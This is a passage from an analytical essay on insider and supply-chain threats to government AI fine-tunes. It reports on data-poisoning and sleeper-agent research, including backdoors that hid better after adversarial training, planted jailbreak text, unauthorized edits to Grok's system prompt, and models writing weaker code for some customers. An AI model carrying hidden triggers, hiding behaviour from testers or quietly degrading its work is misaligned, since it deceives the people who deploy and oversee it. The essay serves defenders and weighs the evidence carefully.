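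| AI agents with goals their developers did not intend | Possible in the near future | Experiments in which models hid their aims, plus a forecast of their abilities |

These likelihoods are qualitative and aren't based on a count of attacks on AI models. Insiders have interfered with AI training, as ByteDance said an intern did in 2024, but there are too few public cases to estimate a rate. The first two categories also overlap, since a foreign government can recruit an employee.

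Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. This reasoning is less convincing for government work, because a company that sells spare parts would have an obvious financial reason to bias the model that drafts the orders.

The report makes four recommendations:

- Intelligence agencies should test the security of AI developers' systems, while specialist firms try to corrupt models on separate test equipment. The specialists would start with full access and lose some of it in each round, which would show how much protection is enough.
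- NIST should write voluntary standards in three levels. The lowest would protect against disgruntled employees and criminal groups with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats.
- Government research agencies should hire three programme managers to work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

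These are proposals for the whole industry and would take years. A contractor can introduce the personnel controls much sooner.

### The controls in a team of four

Suppose four people fine-tune the maintenance-report model. One prepares the data, one runs the training, one tests the result and one packages it for release.

If the reports are classified, all four need a security clearance, which is a government's permission to see classified material, granted after an investigation. The investigation can turn up debts, foreign ties or a criminal record, but it cannot predict how someone will react to being passed over for promotion next year, and it doesn't test technical skill.

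Under least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's job requires. The data preparer could edit examples but not saved weights, and the training engineer could read the examples but not change them. In a team this small, one of the four probably also administers the machines and can get around every restriction. The agency could hold that administrator account itself, or split the password between two people.

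Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorize any change to a dataset and any release of a model. An attacker would then have to recruit or fool a colleague, or steal a second account. The second approval adds little protection if the colleague gives it without checking the work. Reading 10,000 training examples at a minute each takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. That is a lot of work but possible, whereas nobody can read the trillions of words used to train a base model. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad samples to check that data filters still work, and a team could test its human reviewers the same way.

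Separation of duties means that the person who prepared the data does not approve the release. The tester could approve it, as long as the data preparer didn't choose the test questions. An agency employee would be better, since they don't report to the contractor's manager.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite history unnoticed. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

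Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the agency should receive a copy of the latest hash every day. The log would then show who changed an example, though not whether the change was malicious.

US rules also require an insider threat programme at every contractor with a facility clearance, the company-level approval for classified work. Under part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the contractor must appoint a senior official to run the programme. The contractor must also gather and report signs that someone may be a threat, train cleared employees every year and monitor activity on classified systems. In a small firm, the official may well be the team's manager. Monitoring can pick up odd working hours or large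 downloads, but a data preparer who writes a few wrong answers appears to be working normally. If the team first cleans unclassified data on an ordinary office network, the monitoring of classified systems will not cover that work.

### Opexus

Opexus, a Washington company, supplies software for investigations and public records requests to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. On February 18, 2025, it fired two engineers, twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. Within about an hour, Muneeb deleted roughly 96 databases of government information. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and password trafficking in May, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026).

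In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach* (2025), Opexus said it had checked both men's previous seven years. They had pleaded guilty in 2015 to offences that included conspiring to hack a government computer, and Opexus hired them in October 2023 and March 2024, so the convictions fell just outside that period. A web search for their names could have turned up the story. Opexus has since extended its checks to ten years, which would have caught these convictions when it hired the men but would miss them today.

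A customer's check worked better. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation vetted Sohaib before letting him work with its inspector general, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Claims Journal ran as *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Officials at the agency discovered the brothers' records and warned Opexus.

The company also had a procedure for cutting off employees it dismissed, but applied it to only one of the brothers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection at about 4:50 p.m., and he failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb's access still worked. He issued his first delete command at about 4:56 and had finished by 5:52, an average of one database every 35 seconds. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he needed anyone else's approval.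 The Senate HELP Committee (2026) later asked Opexus what safeguards it had against mass deletion. It also noted that the company held a federal cloud security certification that requires personnel screening policies.

That evening Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, and three days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' work laptops. They would not have been able to access an outside copy of the logs.

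An earlier incident more closely resembles tampering with a model. On February 1, while both men were still employees, Muneeb asked for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database, and the password was used to get into that person's email. Engineers should not be able to read users' passwords, so least privilege had failed before anyone was fired. Opexus dismissed the brothers 17 days later, over their old convictions rather than this query, so removing their accounts faster would not have prevented the incident.

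Agencies noticed the outage caused by the deletions, and much of the data could be restored. The Internal Revenue Service found that it had lost no records, according to a letter from the National Archives (Fischer, 2025), but other agencies lost records requests. An engineer who quietly altered a few hundred training examples would cause no outage, and nobody would think to restore the backup. None of the charges involved an AI model, so the case is evidence about access at government contractors, not about how often people tamper with models.

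The law may also be less clear when the attacker is still employed. Prosecutors could argue that the deletions were unauthorized because Opexus had already fired the brothers. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests the main federal computer crime law against an employee who subverts a model using legitimate access.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held sensitive unclassified data up to Impact Level 5, the level for which the Pentagon later cleared the models on GenAI.mil. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they described the work to "digital escorts", US-based staff with security clearances, who entered the commands.

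On paper, this combined three controls: the escort at the keyboard had a clearance, the engineer had no direct access, and every change involved two people. But many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. ProPublica found that some were former military personnel with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One escort said they could not tell whether the work was malicious. Microsoft said it followed government requirements and also reviewed requests internally.

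The customer's oversight was weak too. In August ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department mentioned escorted access but omitted that some of the engineers were in China. By then Microsoft had stopped using China-based teams for this work, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an outside audit. ProPublica did not report any sabotage through the arrangement, so the case is evidence of a weak control rather than of an attack.

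A fine-tuning team could easily repeat this mistake by requiring a cleared official with no machine learning experience to approve a training script or a set of altered weights. The log would show two names, even though only one of those people understood the change.

### Small teams, senior managers and the cost of checking

The obvious remedy is a second specialist with a clearance, but such people are hard to find. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and individual clearances can also delay work. Sohaib Akhter told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him on the understanding that his clearances would come through, but that they never did and the company moved him from task to task. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a government research office near San Francisco for specialists who cannot move to the East Coast, and part-time posts for those who cannot leave their main jobs. These measures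 might help research programmes, but they would do little for a contractor who needs someone inside a closed facility every day.

Small teams also weaken the controls. When two members of the team of four are away, the remaining two approve each other's work. They may be friends, or one may write the other's performance review. Several contractors could share an independent reviewer, but that person would then have access to several models and be a more valuable target.

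Senior staff are even harder to control. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents, though these are analogies, not evidence about AI companies. Volkswagen is the closest, since its cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it. Two-person approval inside the company gives little protection if both people answer to the executive who wants the change. Someone at the agency would have to be one of the two approvers, with enough expertise to know when to refuse.

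The report concedes that many of its measures slow work enough to deter companies from adopting them. It recommends dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams so that no insider understands them all, but warns that this could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who still see the whole system. In a team of four, dividing the knowledge could leave nobody who could notice that an example looks wrong. Close monitoring may also make people reluctant to admit honest mistakes, which the team needs to know about to tell accidents from attacks.

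However, these controls vary greatly in the effort they require. Disabling both brothers' accounts before the meeting would have taken Opexus almost no effort, while having a second specialist read every training example would take a month each time the dataset was replaced. None of these controls covers people who work for neither the contractor nor the agency, such as the maintainer who put a backdoor into the free compression software xz.

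## Has a model been tampered with in these ways?

The five views differ on whether the threat is real. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity are "already happening in the wild". The Pentagon excluded Anthropic without showing that any tampering had occurred. Researchers who test backdoor detectors mostly have to make their own backdoored models, as Microsoft's team did.

No public case appears to show that anyone has backdoored a government fine-tune. The known incidents are more ordinary, and they involve different parts of an AI system:

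| Case | What changed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training jobs, and allegedly shared weights and PyTorch files | An intern admits stopping a colleague's jobs and denies the rest |
| Grok, 2025 | The system prompt | xAI admitted two changes and called them unauthorized |
| PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | A software package | The maintainers confirmed the compromise |
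| LiteLLM, 2026 | A software package | Two released versions stole credentials |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No known change to a model | A breach of the platform |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Possibly training data | The model dropped its safeguards, for a reason that is inferred |
| Qwen3-Coder, 2026 | No known change by an outsider | One company measured a gap in code security |

### Insiders at ByteDance and xAI

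ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 and later sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company claimed that Tian had tampered with a research project in June and July because of a grievance over computing resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Social media posts in October put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024). ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated and said its products were unaffected.

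The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship wages, but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

On a podcast that month, Tian admitted that he had stopped another intern's programs about five times in ten days (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*). He said he did it because that intern had been shutting down other people's jobs, and he rejected the word "poisoning".

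虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) reports that former colleagues published a very different account less than 13 hours after the podcast appeared, and that five of them signed it. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected whole projects. They say Tian altered the weights of a shared text-processing model that one project depended on, and later the PyTorch files on the training cluster, in ways that looked like random faults. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) cautions that these are one side's allegations.

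If the colleagues are right, this is the closest public case to an insider tampering with a model's weights. It would still be sabotage rather than a backdoor, because it made training fail repeatedly.

Their account also helps in judging safeguards. The first project recovered when its author downloaded a fresh copy of the shared model from Hugging Face. Comparing the shared file's hash with the published one's would have exposed the change almost at once, but nobody yet suspected sabotage. The later faults were harder to trace. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took shifts looking for the cause, and the colleagues say Tian attended the meetings. On July 30 someone happened to notice altered code on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it.

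So a large team apparently needed months to explain failures that were interrupting its work every few hours at the worst point.

The colleagues also allege that the image generator Tian gave them to try, supposedly his own project's model, was really PixArt, a model anyone could download. This matters to a government customer because testers who can only send prompts to a service must also take the operator's word for which weights produced the answers.

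Insiders at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had modified the prompt early that morning and got around its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

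Users noticed both changes quickly, and xAI could undo them by editing a few lines of text. Neither change altered the model's weights. The only public evidence that the changes were unauthorized is xAI's own statement, and the company did not name the person responsible for the second one. Two months after the second change, the Pentagon chose xAI as one of its four main AI suppliers.

### Packages and platforms

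For five days in December 2022, a malicious package replaced a component in the nightly test builds of PyTorch, which most fine-tuning code relies on. The maintainers said the package collected files and login keys from Linux machines that installed it, and that the stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

A larger incident followed in March 2026, involving LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. It has about 95 million downloads a month, and more than 2,000 other packages depend on it, according to the software vendor Rotifer. One of them is MLflow, which many teams use to track training runs, so a team could install LiteLLM without having chosen it.

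The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's developers ran the compromised version to check their own code, and it stole a maintainer's credentials. Two versions of LiteLLM then appeared with a program that stole credentials from anyone who installed them. This complicates the advice to add more security tools to a training pipeline, because those tools can themselves be compromised.

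Hugging Face suffered a breach in July. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, reported that former officials and security experts thought old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could open similar paths into government networks. Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, described security staff as constantly racing to find and patch vulnerabilities.

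None of these three compromises is known to have changed a model's weights. Possible tampering matters most at Hugging Face, because many contractors download base models and adapters from the site. A contractor who recorded a file's hash before July can download the file again and check whether its hash still matches. A contractor who kept no hash could ask the model's developer for a signed hash, but few developers had signed their files when researchers last counted.

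Stolen credentials can also help an attacker alter a model's weights. If the LiteLLM program collected a training engineer's cloud key, the thief might be able to overwrite a saved adapter until someone replaced the key. An investigation that stopped after removing the bad package would miss the altered adapter. A team that installed either version should replace its keys and compare its saved models with copies from before March.

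### The DeepSeek claim

Banerjee and Aarne cite a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, as their example of a real-world attack. They write that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safeguards), created the backdoor by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training.

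*Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, reports that a short request mentioning Pliny made DeepSeek's R1 drop its safeguards without using the internet. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained the model on Pliny's repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They call the model's behaviour proof, but they had no access to DeepSeek's training data.

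The conclusion is plausible, since AI companies collect public code in bulk. But R1 could have learned about Pliny from articles and social media posts and played along with the request. Its safeguards might also have been so weak that a similar request would have worked without naming anyone. Repeating the test with an invented name would have helped to separate these explanations, but the article does not describe doing this.

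Observers can easily confuse poisoned training data with text that a model retrieves while answering. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reported a related incident in which Pliny made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene lyrics. Pliny credited text planted online months earlier, which the model found with its search tool. Some observers called this poisoning as well, but the text reached the model while it was answering, so its weights and training data did not have to change. An agency can prevent this on a closed network by not giving the model a web search tool, but any text the model learned in training would still be there.

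Banerjee and Aarne therefore state as fact something their source inferred. Even if the inference is right, the case concerns public text that a developer collected for a general-purpose model. It is not evidence that anyone has gained access to the private data used for a government fine-tune.

### Qwen3-Coder and the US defence contractor

The October 2026 claim about Qwen3-Coder, a freely available programming model from Alibaba, is based on much more data. It resembles the fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding model so that it writes exploitable software for Americans.

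In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes an experiment by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had the model write a web service with accounts, a login and storage for each user's private text. The model wrote 190 apps for each named customer, with Hirundo changing only the phrase in the system prompt that identified the customer. Hirundo then attacked the apps with ready-made exploits and counted an app as hackable if at least one worked.

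The results, as anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) sets them out, were 70 per cent for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent for a Chinese one. The figure that spread is the ratio between them:

70 / 59 = 1.19

Apps for the US contractor were thus 19 per cent more likely to be hackable, a difference of 11 percentage points. Arghire (2026) used the relative figure in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, which readers could easily take to mean that 19 more apps in every hundred were hackable.

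According to Hirundo's statistical tests, the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. But its size is quite uncertain. With 190 apps in each group, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. In a smaller test, Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, and 74 per cent of the 70 apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59 per cent of the 140 apps for neutral customers.

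The experiment covered one model and one task. Hirundo had first tried 11 tasks and chose the one with the clearest gap, so the result is weak evidence about coding in general. The company also sells the remedy. As of November 1, nobody seemed to have repeated the work independently, and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded.

Luria is probably right that the experiment proves the weakness is in the model's weights, but this is less informative than it sounds. Hirundo itself ran the model and changed only a phrase in the prompt, so the different responses had to come from the weights, like any other behavior of the model. How the weakness got there is still unknown, and Hirundo acknowledges that it cannot determine from its study whether anyone put it there on purpose.

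One innocent explanation is that training a model to follow Chinese political rules might also make it less helpful to customers it associates with China's opponents, even if nobody had considered the effect on code. Hirundo's results offer some support for this. After the company retrained the model to remove its political alignment, none of the three gaps it had highlighted was statistically significant.

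However, in one of the other comparisons, the retrained model still wrote weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo took this to mean that the effect now depended on the customer's type of organisation rather than its country. Perhaps defence work has an effect of its own. A model might write longer and more elaborate programs for a defence contractor, which would give an attacker more code to exploit, or its training might have made it cautious with military requests.

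An earlier study by Booz Allen (2026), an American consultancy that does a lot of government work, contains an example of such wariness. The study compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When one of them, MiniMax M2.5, was asked for air-defence software, its visible reasoning included a rule against helping with military activities. It wrote the software anyway, but with more bugs than usual. A badly applied safety rule could produce that result without any plan to weaken American systems.

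Booz Allen found that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for the US government, while the American model did not. The increases ranged from 5 per cent to 130 per cent, and Qwen3-Coder had the largest.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but the models refused so often that these figures rest on only the 1,016 runs that produced code to score. The tests covered five models, eight tasks, 27 descriptions of the customer and two languages. That makes 2,160 basic combinations, or fewer than one scored run for every two, although Booz Allen did repeat its key tests up to 15 times. The models also refused some customers more than others, so the runs left to compare may have differed in more than the customer's name.

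Some of the study's longer prompts also differed in more than nationality. The American character worked on classified systems under strict security standards, while the neutral one got no security guidance. Booz Allen's main comparison avoids this problem because it used simpler, one-line prompts. The company also wrote that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning that the flaws it found in their code were not deliberate hidden entrances.

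Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that Qwen3-Coder writes somewhat weaker code for some American customers, but they do not show tampering. Even if Alibaba caused the gap deliberately, it had full authority to change its own model, although customers would still have received a hidden behaviour they never agreed to.

A contractor who fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder for an agency could pass the weakness on without knowing it. The weakness would also be easily triggered, since an agency's system prompt will often name the agency. Luria cites a finding that 70 per cent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base, so the problem, if it is real, could be widespread outside government. An agency can easily check for it by sending the same coding tasks under several customers' names and attacking the resulting code, as Hirundo did.

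### Why there may be no known case

Attackers may not have needed to tamper with a government fine-tune. The LiteLLM program took credentials, which give immediate access to email, databases and source code. Altering a model takes more skill, and the attacker then has to wait for someone to use it in the right situation. Insiders can also copy what they want. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft over hundreds of confidential documents about AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). There may also be few targets so far, since it is unclear whether the Pentagon has started training models on classified data.

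Someone may also have tampered with a government model without anyone noticing. Most of the incidents above became public because something visibly went wrong or because outsiders could examine the software. Grok gave strange answers to millions of people, and ByteDance's training runs kept crashing. A backdoored model on a classified network would have few users and would give them normal answers nearly all the time, and an agency that found the backdoor would have good reasons to keep it secret.

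How much the silence tells us depends on how likely such a discovery is to become public. If there were n tampered models, and each had a chance p of being found and made public, then, treating them as independent:

chance of no public case = (1 − p)^n

If ten models had been tampered with and p were 50 per cent, the chance of there being no known case would be about 0.1 per cent, so the lack of one would be strong evidence that there weren't ten. If p were 5 per cent, that chance would be about 60 per cent, and the lack of a case would be very weak evidence. For government fine-tunes, p is probably nearer 5 per cent, although nobody has measured it.

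The first explanation has better support, because there are documented thefts and compromised packages. The second is hard to test because it predicts a lack of evidence, so it is a poor basis for claiming that tampering is common. Both can be true, since attackers may usually prefer stolen credentials and occasionally use them to alter a model. Under either explanation, it makes sense to protect the accounts of people who can write to the training data and weights.

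An agency could also collect better evidence by testing a random sample of its fine-tunes for backdoors. If it tested 100 and found nothing, using a test that catches 80 per cent of backdoors, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 4 per cent of its fine-tunes had one. It could publish that result without describing the models. However, the result depends on the 80 per cent detection rate, and a rate measured on backdoors made by researchers may not hold for one made by a foreign intelligence service.

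## How much tampering does it take, and does it last?

There is no confirmed case to study, so the best evidence on how hard it is to corrupt a model comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Ordinary quality checks would be enough if an attacker needed to control a large share of the training data, because somebody would probably notice, or if later training removed the damage, because a customer could just keep training.

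### A fixed number of poisoned examples

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers suggests that an attacker does not need to control a large share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. As is usual, they trained the larger models on more clean text, so the largest got over 20 times as much as the smallest.

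At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The hidden behaviour was harmless, though. The poisoned models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input, and the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls these "low-stakes behaviors" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne went further than the evidence when they took the result to suggest that a few samples could poison language models "of any size".

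The same study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to a government's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. An equation fitted to the Llama results implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four. The team warns that other equations could fit the same results, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the clean data clearly gave almost no protection.

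Ordinary quality checks would not have helped either. The team gave 100 easy science questions to a poisoned Llama model and to one fine-tuned without poison. The poisoned model got 75 right and the clean one 50, so a customer choosing between them on test scores would have picked the poisoned one. The original model had scored 95 before any fine-tuning. The poisoned model may have scored higher than the clean one simply because its training data was more varied.

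### Model size and skewed data

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) examines whether larger models are easier to corrupt. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2 per cent were poisoned. One kind of poison trained models to help with harmful requests, another trained them to show political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code.

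Larger models picked up the harmful answers and the political bias faster. The trend was similar for the code backdoor but was not statistically significant after the full training. Google's Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite pattern, and the researchers could not tell whether its larger versions were unusually robust or its smallest unusually weak. Without Gemma 2, the trend toward faster learning in larger models was significant for all three kinds of poison by the end of training. This is only modest support, because the researchers already knew Gemma 2 was the exception when they excluded it.

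A later comparison casts doubt on any simple rule about size. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Some attacks that had worked on older models were much less effective on newer ones. An agency therefore can't determine its own risk from results for other models.

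Some of this damage can happen without an attacker. Bowen and colleagues designed the political bias experiment to represent a company that accidentally collected an unbalanced set of news articles, and Li and colleagues found that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. If a model fine-tuned for a government customer is slanted, or refuses less than it did before, the contractor may have been careless rather than dishonest.

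### Screening and diluting the data

Suppliers can screen the examples that customers upload. When Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024, its moderation system blocked several of their poisoned models. They then got a different poisoned dataset past it, and the resulting version of GPT-4o refused only 4 per cent of a set of harmful requests, down from 94 per cent. OpenAI may well have improved its screening since, but the episode shows that passing a screen is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. Research in 2026, including a study Anthropic published in October, found that training data can pass safety screening and still leave a model misaligned, meaning it acts in ways its developers did not intend.

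Another precaution is to mix doubtful data with plenty of good data. This made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, though it weakened the poison in some earlier work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it made the poison more effective. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on poisoned examples alone, and it never showed the hidden behaviour, which was answering in German. After they added clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. In a more worrying test, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

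Clarke and colleagues think the contrast with clean examples helps the model learn what the poisoned ones have in common. Unrelated clean data usually weakened or eliminated the effect. The team tested only two small language models and an image classifier, using poisoned data they had made themselves, so nobody knows how often this would happen by chance or in a large model.

Still, Clarke and colleagues' results undermine the common practice of testing each batch of training examples separately and combining those that pass. A batch can look harmless on its own but corrupt the model once it is combined with the rest. It is safer for a contractor to train a model on the combined dataset and test that model. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates or tags that identify each example's source before mixing the batches, though they have not tested this. A contractor could preserve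 provenance by recording the sources in a separate file.

### What later training removes

The usual starting point on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude, and standard safety training failed to remove them. One method was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

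Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with five backdoored Llama models, using versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked completely or mostly on four of the five, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it.

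Backdoors also sometimes disappeared early in ordinary training and returned later. An agency that tested its model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone. But the same researchers easily trained the backdoors out of three models that others had made. They concluded that lasting backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 study suggests, and that the results depend on technical choices nobody yet understands well.

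Souly and colleagues had more success removing backdoors. Further fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated the backdoor in their poisoned Llama models. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced, but didn't eliminate, a backdoor that made the model switch languages. However, those examples taught the exact opposite of the hidden behaviour, so a customer would have to know what the behaviour was to write them. The team also states that it did not show any attack surviving realistic post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

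In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a contractor adapting somebody else's model. They planted a backdoor in three coding models and then trained them on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. The trigger worked every time before the clean fine-tuning and between 7 and 20 per cent of the time after it, depending on the model. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, barely changed those rates. The models were weak at programming by current standards, and each solved fewer than one in ten of the benchmark's tasks at the end.

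A backdoor that works 7 per cent of the time is less useful to an attacker, but it is also harder to confirm. If each attempt is independent:

chance of seeing it at least once in n tries = 1 − (1 − 0.07)^n

A tester who already knew the trigger would need to try it about 42 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. One who tried it once and got a normal answer would learn very little.

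### What carries over to a government fine-tune

The finding about the number of poisoned examples carries over best. If the maintenance-report model learns from 10,000 examples, 250 of them would be 2.5 per cent, which one person on a labelling team could write in the normal course of work. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any material into a training set, and less by how much they could insert. An insider on the data team avoids that difficulty because they already have access to the training data.

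The dataset's small size also helps defenders. If 100 of the 10,000 examples were bad, a reviewer who read 200 at random would have an 87 per cent chance of reading at least one bad example. At a minute each, the review would take a little over three hours. But in some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples did not visibly show the behaviour they taught, so a reviewer could read a bad one and pass it. If there is only one reviewer, nobody else will notice what that person misses.

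Repeated retraining can weaken a backdoor or plant it again, depending on the method. If the contractor continues from last year's adapter with new, clean reports, the backdoor may fade, as it did in several of these experiments. But contractors may instead start again from the base model with all the old examples plus the new ones, and they have to train a new adapter whenever the supplier replaces the base model. If the poisoned examples are still in the file, the model learns them again each time, even if further training on clean reports would have removed the backdoor.

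Deleting a distrusted contributor's examples and retraining from the original base model therefore seems a better remedy than trying to train a backdoor out. For a small adapter, this might take about an hour. It only works if the records show who wrote each example, and it doesn't address a backdoor in the base model. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that the contractor's fine-tuning would weaken such a backdoor but not reliably remove it.

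Other features of the experiments make tampering look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew their own pipelines and could try again when an attack failed, whereas an outsider would have to guess how the data was filtered and mixed. That difference is smaller for an insider. Most of the hidden behaviours were also crude, such as gibberish or a change of language, because these are easy to measure. A model that ordered slightly too many parts from one supplier, and only in certain circumstances, would have to learn something subtler. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and in Bowen and colleagues' tests most of the GPT models failed to learn the code backdoor.

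The largest gap in the evidence is about the models that governments are now buying. The largest open model in these experiments had 72 billion weights, and the newest closed one was GPT-4o, from 2024. No researchers appear to have published a test in which they poisoned a current frontier model through its supplier's own fine-tuning service and then followed it through several rounds of retraining. The trends with model size are too inconsistent to extrapolate to these newer models. An agency could ask the supplier to run such a test with a harmless planted behaviour and share the results before the agency signs a contract.

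## Would records and reviews catch a trusted contributor? SolarWinds and xz

Poisoning experiments show how little bad data it can take to corrupt a model, but not whether anyone would catch the person who added it. No public case shows this for a fine-tuned model, so the closest evidence comes from two attacks on ordinary software. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers used updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, to break into US government networks. In 2024 a volunteer who had spent more than two years gaining trust on the xz project released a backdoored version of its compression software.

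Only xz involved a trusted contributor. In the SolarWinds case, outsiders had taken over some of a trusted company's systems. But in both cases the bad file came from the source customers expected, with the usual signs that it was genuine.

### SolarWinds

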